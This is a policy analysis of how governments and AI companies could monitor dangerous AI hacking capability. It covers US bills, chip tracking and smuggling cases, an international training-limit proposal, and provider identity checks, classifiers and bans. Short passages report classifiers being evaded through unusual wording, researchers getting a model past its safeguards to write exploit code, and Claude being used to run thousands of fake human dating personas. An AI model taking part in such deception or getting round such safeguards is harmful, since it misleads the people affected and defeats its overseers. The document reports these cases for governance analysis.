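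On 29 September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic made a separate set of promises. The accord had no dates at first, but the companies and the administration's AI task force have since agreed on some, which Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and publish a timeline for technical controls. Minimum internal standards should follow by 31 January 2027, and each company also aims to have held a review by an independent board committee by then. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish any work. The six companies do not include Amazon, which makes the leading American open-weight model, or any Chinese developer.

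China requires more, but for a different purpose. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The requirement depends on public reach rather than compute or dangerous ability, so a company that uses a powerful model only internally does not have to file. Officials can hold up a service by not accepting its filing, which makes the requirement much like a licence for popular chatbots. The system is good evidence that a large country can make developers wait before launch, but it reveals little about whether such waiting keeps hacking ability from spreading. Two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.ai, released the strongest open-weight hacking models of the autumn.

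### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals to make review compulsory. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised version of FRONTIER with the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would place a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, although FRONTIER's July text would have overridden new state duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting.

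| Bill | Who tests | Who can block a model | When duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Private verifiers licensed by the government | Commerce Secretary, by temporary emergency order (July text) | After rulemakings with 180-day deadlines (July text) |
| MONITOR | Independent verifiers | The regulator, because release needs its approval | No date reported |
| SAFE | Government evaluators placed inside the companies | Commerce Secretary | Emergency power almost at once, most other duties after 18 months |

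The bills differ most over who should do the testing. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues for private verifiers because funding a government agency to run tests would be premature when adequate ones don't exist yet. Fathom, an organisation that supports FRONTIER, adds that competing verifiers can keep improving their methods without a new law, and that the government can revoke the licence of any verifier whose work fails. But it also wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems early.

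Under the July text, each very large developer would hire its own verifier, and a verifier that depends on a handful of clients has reason not to upset them. The bill requires an annual report on the verifiers' independence, which would be more likely to reveal this problem than to fix it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that with roughly five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. That seems right for so few developers, but private verifiers become more attractive if the number of covered developers grows to fifty.

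SAFE goes furthest in other ways. It would set federal safety standards, make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, and cover models that a company uses only internally. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could also require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' abilities or development inputs grow. If officials expressed those limits in training compute, the limits would have the same weaknesses as any compute threshold, as would the international caps that some researchers propose.

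SAFE's long delay is harder to defend. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most duties would begin in July 2028. If downloadable models kept trailing the frontier by four to seven months, as they have recently, hacking abilities that were new when the bill passed would have been downloadable for 11 to 14 months before the first compulsory test. The delay does less damage if the tests target the frontier, because they would still catch whatever was new in 2028. But they would come too late for a fixed ability that appeared in the meantime.

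The emergency power only partly fills the gap, because the Secretary could order a halt but would have to learn of the danger from voluntary reviews, leaks or the companies themselves. The sponsors have time to change this, since *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes them as still seeking comments on the text.

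A law could require a faster start. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* summarises a 2025 bill by Senator Josh Hawley that would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a compulsory testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that refuse. But hiring evaluators and agreeing on standards takes time, and a programme that opens without staff will either approve models it hasn't examined or delay them all. Congress could reduce these problems by phasing in the duties. Registering developers and reporting incidents need few specialists and could begin within weeks, with formal safety standards following later.

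### Ways to keep a test current

FRONTIER's main provisions went from a discussion draft to an introduced bill in seven weeks, which *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as fast for Congress on any subject. But passing a bill is harder than introducing one, and a test that only a new law can change will usually be out of date. There are four main alternatives, and a regime can use more than one.

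**Scheduled review.** SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to assess each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether the law's definitions still fit, and to send recommendations to the legislature. This produces a public record and a regular occasion to act, but doesn't require anyone to act. A year is also longer than the current lag, and a fixed schedule lets companies time their lobbying.

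The European Commission can amend the AI Act's thresholds itself unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Under the June order, the NSA director can change the American test without asking Congress. Officials with this delegated power can react within months or even days.

They can also misuse it. Regulatory capture is the more likely danger when a few companies care intensely about one number, employ most of the people who understand it, and may later hire the official who sets it. SAFE's evaluators would face similar pressure every day because they would work inside the firms they assess. An official could also act arbitrarily, tightening the test for a company that had annoyed the government and relaxing it for a friend.

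Published reasons and a right to challenge the decision in court help against both dangers. The official should have to explain a refusal to change the number as well as a change. FRONTIER's one-way power gives officials less room to harass small firms, but captured officials could still do what the largest firms would most like.

A law can use **automatic indexing**, a formula that changes the threshold without requiring a new decision each time. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), a bill on chip sales to certain countries, would create a standard that updates every year. For models, a legislature that wants the threshold to track a fixed level of capability could cut the compute threshold by 60% a year, to match the estimated progress of algorithms.

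The formula would then be a second proxy that could go wrong. If the true rate were 60% but the law assumed 50%, the threshold would be about three times too high after five years. Even a correct formula would lower the threshold from 10^26 to about 10^22 in ten years, roughly a thirtieth of the compute used to train GPT-3. The authority would then have to deal with every small laboratory, the situation Toner describes with the analogy of ever weaker uranium.

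A formula that targets the frontier would move the other way, for instance by covering every model within ten points of the best score on Epoch's index. That keeps the number of covered models manageable. But a dangerous model would no longer be covered once the frontier had moved far enough ahead of it, and a model's score can shift when Epoch re-estimates the index, as Kimi K2's did by about six points.

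**Expiry dates.** A threshold or an order can be set to lapse unless officials renew it, which forces them to look at the evidence again. Under FRONTIER's July text, a provisional order against a model expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewal requires a new finding. This helps protect against a Secretary who blocks a model for political reasons and then forgets about it. But a useful rule could also lapse because of a deadlock or a change of staff, and companies may decide to wait for it to expire.

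The two orders together last up to 135 days, or about four and a half months, which is within the range of the measured lag in the spread of abilities. By the time the Secretary had to justify a renewal, an open-weight model might offer the same help, and the developer could argue that its own model no longer met the bill's definition of catastrophic risk.

The right trigger depends on whether the rule targets a fixed ability or the frontier. For a fixed ability, a secret test with a stable pass mark needs less updating than a compute threshold, and experts can replace questions that no longer work without changing what a pass means. Someone still needs the power to lower the compute threshold that selects models for the test. For the frontier, a formula tied to the leading models is reasonable, provided that duties don't lapse merely because a model has aged. In either case, emergency orders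 should expire.

### Whether developers should need approval

MONITOR would require approval before release, which Hashim and colleagues see as formalising what the Trump administration already does. That is a fairly strong argument for it, because a company that waits for informal permission has no published standard, deadline or appeal. Under FRONTIER's emergency procedure, a developer could seek a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. A licensing law could offer the same protections.

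Requiring approval also puts the decision before release. A duty to report an open-weight model after release comes too late, because the weights can't be recalled. A compulsory rule also covers companies that would never have volunteered for review.

However, approval can be no better than the tests behind it. If evaluators can't yet tell which models are dangerous, a licence may give the public false confidence, and companies may use it as a defence when something goes wrong. Approval also gives officials great power over a few valuable firms, which creates the dangers of capture and favouritism already described. A slow review delays new defensive tools for the people who need them.

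A blueprint by OpenAI would require CAISI to evaluate each model before release, but CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation was late. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that this requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to evaluate models on time.

Suppose, for illustration, that developers submit 30 models a year and the agency can review 12. If developers may release a model when the agency hasn't responded, 18 models are released without review. If they must wait for approval, 18 models are still waiting at the end of the first year, and a newly submitted one faces a wait of a year and a half. Neither outcome is tolerable, and more staff would fix both. A narrower trigger for review would also help. If a quick preliminary test showed that only ten of the 30 models came near the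 dangerous level, the agency could review all ten and approve the rest without a full review.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress is weaker than FRONTIER and arguably makes it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. That criticism is strong if the alternative is today's informal practice, but weaker if a court decides that the practice has no legal basis, as one might, because the June order disclaims any authority to require approval.

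Approval does almost nothing directly to stop determined offenders, because they will not apply for it. It affects them indirectly, by delaying other developers' release of models that offenders could have downloaded, copied or abused. The delay matters most when a model is well ahead of anything already available. Compulsory approval therefore makes sense for the few models that pass a fixed test of dangerous ability before any open-weight model has. Reviewers would have a firm deadline, with a short extension if they missed it. Notification is probably enough for a model whose abilities anyone can already download, because refusing approval would burden its developer without keeping those abilities from anyone.

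## Tracking chips and large computing clusters

A developer who never applies for approval still needs chips to train a large model, and chips are the easiest part of AI to monitor. Nvidia designs most of the chips in the leading clusters. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. An authority that wants to count new chips can therefore start at a few factories. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), expect chips to remain a useful point of control even if AI methods change, because specialised chips do AI work much better than ordinary hardware.

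Large clusters also use too much electricity to hide easily. An H100, the Nvidia chip researchers often use as a unit of measurement, draws about 700 watts, or roughly 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server and cooling. A cluster of 100,000 needs about 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes, but a cluster of 16 needs only about 22 kilowatts, less than one fast charger for electric cars.

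### Following a chip from the seller to the user

The oldest check is the export licence. An American exporter of controlled chips applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, and names the buyer and the intended use. BIS can refuse or attach conditions. This system is already in use, and together with sales records it shows who first bought a chip. But a chip may pass through a server maker, a dealer and a cloud company before anyone uses it, and the records become less reliable with each resale.

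Sellers can reduce this problem by checking who owns the buyer, whether it has a data centre big enough for its order, and whom it is buying for. They can do this now, but the checks work poorly if sellers don't share what they learn. Super Micro, an American server maker, says it stopped doing business with Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, in February 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list only in June, after Commerce Department investigators had asked for its sales records. With a shared list of refused buyers, Nvidia could have learned of Super Micro's decision four months earlier.

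A chip could also help to prove where it is. In the most demanding version, a trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a reply that only it could have produced. The time this takes sets a limit on the distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a request to a chip and gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip can't be in China. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because networks are often slow. The authority also needs a rule for chips that don't reply at all, since such a chip may be broken, unplugged or stolen.

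The industry disagrees about how ready chip tracking is. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could do it. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. The timing method is simple, so the harder questions are probably cost, security and what to do about chips that fail the check.

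A location check would not reveal that a Chinese developer was renting a chip in Malaysia over the internet. Only the cloud company can see who the user is. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, the chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips in this way in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

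Customer checks would make cloud companies confirm the identity, ownership and purpose of anyone renting a large amount of computing. They could start fairly quickly, because providers already measure use to bill customers. They could also leave most customers alone, because few students or small firms rent as much as 1,000 chips for a month. That is enough for about 10^24 FLOP at the speed assumed earlier for training runs, 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second per chip. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those training large models, but it hadn't finalised the rule when President Biden left office a year later. The checks are weakest when a customer is acting for someone else, and they don't apply to a developer that owns its data centre.

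### Looking at the data centre

BIS already sends people abroad to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. In June 2025 its agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean law enforcement officers and interviewed the company's chief executive, Alice Huang.

Inspectors don't have to examine every server. If a fraction f of the servers is missing, the chance that a random sample of n reveals at least one gap is about

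1 − (1 − f)^n

If 10% of the servers are missing, a random sample of 30 will reveal a gap 96% of the time. If 1% are missing, the same sample will reveal one only 26% of the time, and inspectors would need to check about 300 servers for a 95% chance of finding a gap. Sampling works only if inspectors choose the servers themselves, arrive with little warning, and make sure each server is genuine and working. AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that American prosecutors allege smugglers deceived inspectors about servers already on their way to China. An inspection that the operator can prepare for may be worse than none, because it can produce a clean record even when servers are missing.

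Analysts can already use satellite images and electricity data, without the operator's permission, to find a very large data centre under construction and to compare its apparent size with the number of chips its owner admits to having. These methods cannot find 16 chips in an office. Harack and colleagues think that such methods can show another state's activities in outline, such as how much it is investing in computing and power, but cannot reliably show what its computers are doing. Koonin objects that a cluster training a dangerous model looks like one forecasting the weather. That objection therefore holds for satellite images, but it is weaker when inspectors can go inside.

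Even inspectors inside a data center would struggle to tell whether its operator was following a rule about what the chips may compute. Harack and colleagues assess whether states could verify each other's compliance with several kinds of agreement, today and after five years of serious work.

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of work? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool AI resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
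| Share AI chips with another state | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Inspectors need some way to know what the chips in a data centre did, but a government will not let a rival's inspectors read its military files or its companies' model weights. Harack and colleagues suggest installing simple, single-purpose devices in data centres to record evidence of the computing. A separate data centre that both sides have inspected and trust would then test that evidence against the rules and reveal only whether it passed. Both sides would have to be sure that the devices recorded all the computing without leaking any secrets. Nobody has yet built such a system at the necessary scale.

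Their five-year estimate is more cautious than it looks, because they assume that algorithms will improve quickly and that even intelligence agencies' use of AI may need checking. They also assume that developers will be able to spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency, so the checks would have to cover small data centres too.

### What smuggling reveals about the controls

Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Such estimates have to combine reports of individual deals with judgements about how many deals went unreported. The range is too wide to show whether enforcement is improving from year to year.

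Prosecutions give firmer evidence about particular cases, but not about the total amount of smuggling, since more charges could mean more smuggling or better policing. Under the Trump administration, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026).

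The biggest test so far involves Megaspeed. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and the Justice Department took over the criminal side after the June 2025 inspection. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro, co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, former sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and former contractor Ting-Wei Sun. On 8 December they also charged Shuwei Shao, the owner of a Chinese electronics company. They allege that Shao paid for servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers and arranged their shipment to China, and that Shao, Liaw and Chang conspired to divert servers worth more than $2.5 billion.

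No court has ruled on most of these accusations. The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Chang and Shao are fugitives. Prosecutors have charged neither Megaspeed, which says its business is lawful, nor Super Micro, which blames "three rogue individuals" for evading its checks.

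House lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and he faced a public Senate hearing two days later. Lawmakers were interested partly because he had not disclosed a relationship with Alice Huang, whom American officials accuse of having links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the allegation, and Jensen Huang denied sharing sensitive information.

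Huang's testimony about smuggling matters more for the design of a monitoring regime. He told the senators he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement of it. But according to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), he maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and had not knowingly sold to any company that diverted chips. He also told Congress he had seen no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted any, but the indictment five days later alleged that it had helped to do so. The week of the hearing, Nvidia also told the Securities and Exchange Commission that it would delay its quarterly report while it examined possible export-control violations.

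The controls could be failing even if all of Huang's statements are true. A company can follow every rule about its direct customers while those customers resell its chips to buyers who send them to China. Because the company earns money on each sale, it has little reason to check further than the law requires. Making sellers partly responsible for what happens after the first sale would give them more reason to check, but they would also turn away more honest buyers in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia.

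The alleged scheme was large enough to supply the chips for training a frontier model. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, $2.5 billion would buy roughly 80,000 of them. At the speed used above, a single cluster of that size could do 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold for a frontier model, in about 36 days. No public evidence shows that the servers went to one cluster, and the indictment refers to several customers. But the first charges came well over a year after the investigation began, so anyone with such a cluster could have finished many training runs by then.

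Still, the controls seem to have had some effect. Microsoft alone bought about 485,000 of Nvidia's leading chips in 2024, according to the research firm Omdia, more than three times CNAS's median estimate for all chips smuggled into China that year. Smuggling also makes computing more expensive. If it raises the price by half, and the cost of a given AI ability falls threefold a year, the formula for delay from the discussion of deterrence gives ln(1.5)/1.10, or 0.37 years. A buyer who can get every chip from smugglers would therefore lose between four and five months, and one who needs more than smugglers can supply would wait longer.

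### The chip measures in Congress

On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. It was not yet law, but the House could vote within days, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The bill includes three chip measures that lawmakers had been trying to add since July. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes the main provisions.

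- Congress would get power over exports of advanced chips, and Nvidia could not sell its Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.
- Businesses would have to track their chips to prevent smuggling.
- The United States would press its allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Chris McGuire, who worked on Biden's National Security Council, says negotiators softened this measure but kept a ban on using American technology in several important machines.
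- The Commerce Department would have to require licences for remote access to AI chips.

The last provision addresses the problem that location checks miss. Its value will depend on how much computing a customer can rent before needing a licence, and on whether foreign cloud companies cooperate. The first provision leaves a large exception. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, notes that Washington still allows case-by-case sales of the H200, which is one generation older than Blackwell. Legal sales, unlike smuggling, give the authority a record of the buyer, but they also add to the computing power that the controls are meant to limit.

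The tracking measure comes from the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose the security mechanism, which could be company declarations or periodic inspections instead of location signals. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal training, makes the good objection that merely periodic inspections may be predictable, whereas nuclear inspectors learned to insist on short notice. Company declarations are an even weaker check on smugglers, who are willing to lie.

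Rehman also objects to the deadlines. The March version gives the department up to a year to require a mechanism on exported chips. If the final law keeps that deadline and passes this month, chips could be exported without one until December 2027. The wording covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it would do little about chips already abroad that stay where they are. The department could act sooner and should, at least for the largest shipments.

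### Whether the controls have helped China's chipmakers

Beijing objected to the measures in July, as Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. A more awkward objection for Washington is that the controls have sped up the development they were supposed to slow. Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025, saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95% to 50% in four years. Chinese AI companies that could no longer count on American chips had a strong reason to buy from Huawei and other domestic makers, and to write software that needed less computing.

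Huang has an interest in the debate because the controls reduce Nvidia's sales, but his argument doesn't depend on his motives. Its main weakness is that China was already trying to replace foreign chips. The government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the American controls of October 2022, so some of the later progress would have happened anyway. And however motivated China is, its factories find it much harder to make leading chips in large numbers without ASML's most advanced machines, which the company has never sold there.

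The smuggling is evidence against the strongest version of the claim, because Chinese buyers would not pay extra for smuggled American chips, or rent them in Malaysia, if equally good ones were easily available at home. The controls have probably increased demand for Chinese chips while restricting the equipment needed to make them. The restriction seems to matter more in the short run, but it might not over ten years. Nobody can observe how fast China's chip industry would have grown without the controls.

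Monitoring could suffer even if American export controls slow China down. American authorities can ask for records when Nvidia sells a chip legally, but they have no such right over chips that Huawei designs and Chinese factories make. As Chinese production grows, American export rules will reveal less about China's total computing power, and checking the rest would require China's agreement.

### A limit on training for every country

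In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an agreement that would bind the leading countries as well. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that argues that superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) could cause human extinction. They want to stop anyone from building it until researchers know how to do so safely, which they think might take decades.

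The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The 10^24 limit is a tenth of the EU's compute threshold and a hundredth of California's. It would rule out new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24), both of which anyone can already download.

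The coalition would first locate existing chips. Governments would combine sales records and compulsory reporting with intelligence, electricity data, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. They would then track new chips from the factories. Owners could not keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored site. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to these sites to check whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might later do some of this checking.

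The 16-chip limit fits the two FLOP thresholds fairly well. At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second per chip, someone with an unmonitored cluster of the permitted size could reach 10^22 FLOP and break the approval rule in about 18 days, but would need about five years to reach 10^24 and break the ban. Faster arithmetic at lower precision would shorten both times. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would still let most universities and small companies own a few chips.

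Better algorithms are a bigger problem for the proposal. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by 60% a year, as assumed earlier, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 10^24 in five years and would no longer require a banned run. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or undermine the checks. Such a restriction is much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because researchers can work on ideas with small experiments and a whiteboard. Governments would also have to decide which parts of computer science people may study.

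Scher and colleagues at MIRI believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. This seems to contradict Harack and colleagues, who think states cannot yet verify rules about computing in data centres. Much of the difference is about what governments would tolerate. Harack and colleagues look for checks that would protect even military secrets, and those do not exist yet. Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors inside data centres and accept a risk that sensitive information leaks. Governments frightened enough to sign the agreement might accept that risk too, but Scher and colleagues admit that the political will is currently missing.

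### What the leading country would gain

A leading state has reason to refuse, because it would have to stop its own companies and let a rival's inspectors into its data centres in return for information about competitors that are behind it. It can already restrict those competitors' access to chips and photograph their data centres without giving them anything. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's lead among the drawbacks of their plan. Koonin worries about authoritarian governments that comply only when it suits them. If a rival did this, the leader could give up its advantage and still face a secret project.

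The strength of this argument depends on how long the lead would last and what the leader fears. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years. These figures support an agreement over a unilateral pause, but they also show that the leader has only a modest advantage to give up. They don't establish whether the leader would keep that advantage if the race continued.

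If American officials mainly fear a more powerful Chinese military, they would give up more than they gain from mutual monitoring as long as export controls keep working. If they fear that nobody can control a superintelligent system, building one first would not protect them, and they would benefit greatly from knowing that China has stopped. They would also need different levels of proof in the two cases. A state protecting a military advantage would want to detect small violations, while one trying to prevent superintelligence mainly needs to find projects large enough to produce it.

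Before either government limited its training, the two could make less ambitious agreements that require less of the leader, such as exchanging estimates of their largest clusters or testing verification devices in a data centre with no military work. Harack and colleagues argue that states generally benefit from developing ways to verify agreements, because better missile verification near the end of the Cold War made new treaties possible. The devices take years to develop, so a government that waits to start until it wants an agreement may be unable to verify one.

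### Models too small for chip controls to reach

All these checks suit frontier training runs, which still need thousands of chips in buildings that an authority can find. They are much less useful once someone has released a dangerous model, because running a model takes far less computing than training it. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120B to run on a single H100-class chip, although training it took more FLOP than MIRI's agreement would allow. That agreement would let a person keep up to 16 such chips unmonitored, which is more than enough to run the model.

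Lowering the limit to one chip would not solve this. Smaller models keep improving, and they run on gaming computers, which millions of people own and no authority registers. Inspectors would eventually have to enter homes to enforce a fixed-capability target through hardware. Chip controls can still delay the first training of a dangerous model and limit how many copies an offender can run at once.

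## Checking who uses hosted models

A person who owns no chips can use some of the most powerful models by opening an account with the provider, which can check each user's identity and requests.

### Identity checks

Providers usually let people open an account with little more than an email address or phone number, and ask for proof of identity only when they see a higher risk. OpenAI started with developers. Since April 2025, organisations have had to show a physical identity document to use its advanced models through its programming interface. Each document can be used to verify only one organisation every 90 days, so verifying a thousand organisations at once requires a thousand documents. These details come from Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, a Chinese article that also reports similar checks on some ordinary ChatGPT users in June 2026.

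Anthropic verifies identity with a passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may also ask for a live selfie. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an outside company, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when needed, for example to review an appeal. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that the policy behind these checks was due to take effect on 8 July. A spokesman said it would affect only a small group whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned. Anthropic can also require identification when its systems detect signs that someone is reselling access or connecting from a country it doesn't serve, such as China, Russia or Iran. Accounts that fail the check lose access.

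An identity check confirms that a face matches a document, but not what the customer wants the model for or who will be using the account next week. Many fraudsters have valid passports. The check is more useful after something has gone wrong, because it gives the police a name to start from and stops a banned customer from returning with just a new email address. Customers can get around both by borrowing or buying someone else's identity.

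### Vetted access and the release of Mythos

A provider can choose which customers get access to the most dangerous abilities instead of waiting to see who signs up. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview. The first 50 or so partners joined its Project Glasswing programme in April 2026 and used the model to look for flaws in their own software. They had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June, when Anthropic added about 150 more organisations.

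Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company chose partners for the project. A successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners came from over 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model.

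It is sensible to choose partners by the damage an attack would do, but outsiders can't check how well Anthropic did this. The trade publication IDM reports that the company declined to name the organisations or countries. Government involvement doesn't necessarily make the choice more open. The White House order of 2 June lets agencies help select trusted partners for other advanced models, but A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* notes that the order contains no selection criteria.

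A provider can get to know 200 organisations individually, but not the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers that Anthropic thinks will probably need the best hacking tools to defend themselves. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program tries to vet users on a larger scale. Anthropic (2026) describes three levels of access, introduced on 6 October, that let verified security professionals do advanced work with fewer blocked requests. Members must let the company retain their data. Avis (2026), in *Papers at the Front Door*, notes that the US government helps review the top level.

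In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Moonshot's downloadable Kimi K3.1 Pro came out five months later and did about as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. By that measure, the first 50 partners had a head start of about seven months, and the next 150 had about five.

### Detection, review and bans

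Whatever a provider knows about its customers, it also has to watch what they do. It uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that examine requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic sorts hacking-related requests to its public model Claude Fable 5 into four classes:

- Prohibited requests, such as writing ransomware, offer much more to attackers than to defenders, and the classifiers should block them all.
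- High-risk dual-use requests, such as developing a working attack on a software flaw, are routine for professional testers who have the owner's permission.
- Low-risk dual-use requests, such as listing the systems an organisation exposes to the internet, lean towards defence, and the classifiers let many through.
- Benign requests, such as debugging, should pass.

The second class is the hardest because the same request can come from a criminal or from a bank's own security team. Telling them apart requires knowing who is asking and who authorised the work. Fable 5 therefore blocks such requests until Anthropic has better ways to limit them to people it trusts. Vetting gives the provider some of the information missing from a request's text.

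Anthropic also sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that they miss fewer harmful ones. Some people still get past classifiers by wording their requests in unusual ways, and Anthropic doubts that any developer can prevent this completely.

Providers can detect other misuse only by comparing activity across many conversations and accounts. In April 2026, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented characters on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. The characters talked with at least 25,000 people over two weeks. Each conversation resembled ordinary role-play and didn't show that users were being deceived or charged.

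Human investigators take over when an alert seems serious. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a team that reviews the activity, tries to work out who is behind it and bans the accounts involved. As Anthropic explained in March 2025, software that summarises large numbers of conversations helps investigators find patterns without reading everything. But they can review only what the company has kept. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Fable 5, which some customers dislike. Other services let business customers use models with no data retention. One platform for life scientists, some of them at military institutes, used such a service to hide its requests from Anthropic.

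Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). But banned users can come back. The operator of the life-science platform returned within days of losing its accounts in May 2026. Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and act against the whole group at once.

Providers also need to warn each other, because otherwise the next provider has to discover the same offender on its own. The dating studio used several companies' models for different jobs, and the life-science platform sent a competitor requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes sharing technical signs of abuse with other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities.

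### The export order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop one group of people from using two models, but Anthropic could not tell who belonged to the group.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify some software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The government learned of the researchers' report.

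On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order applied immediately and the company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

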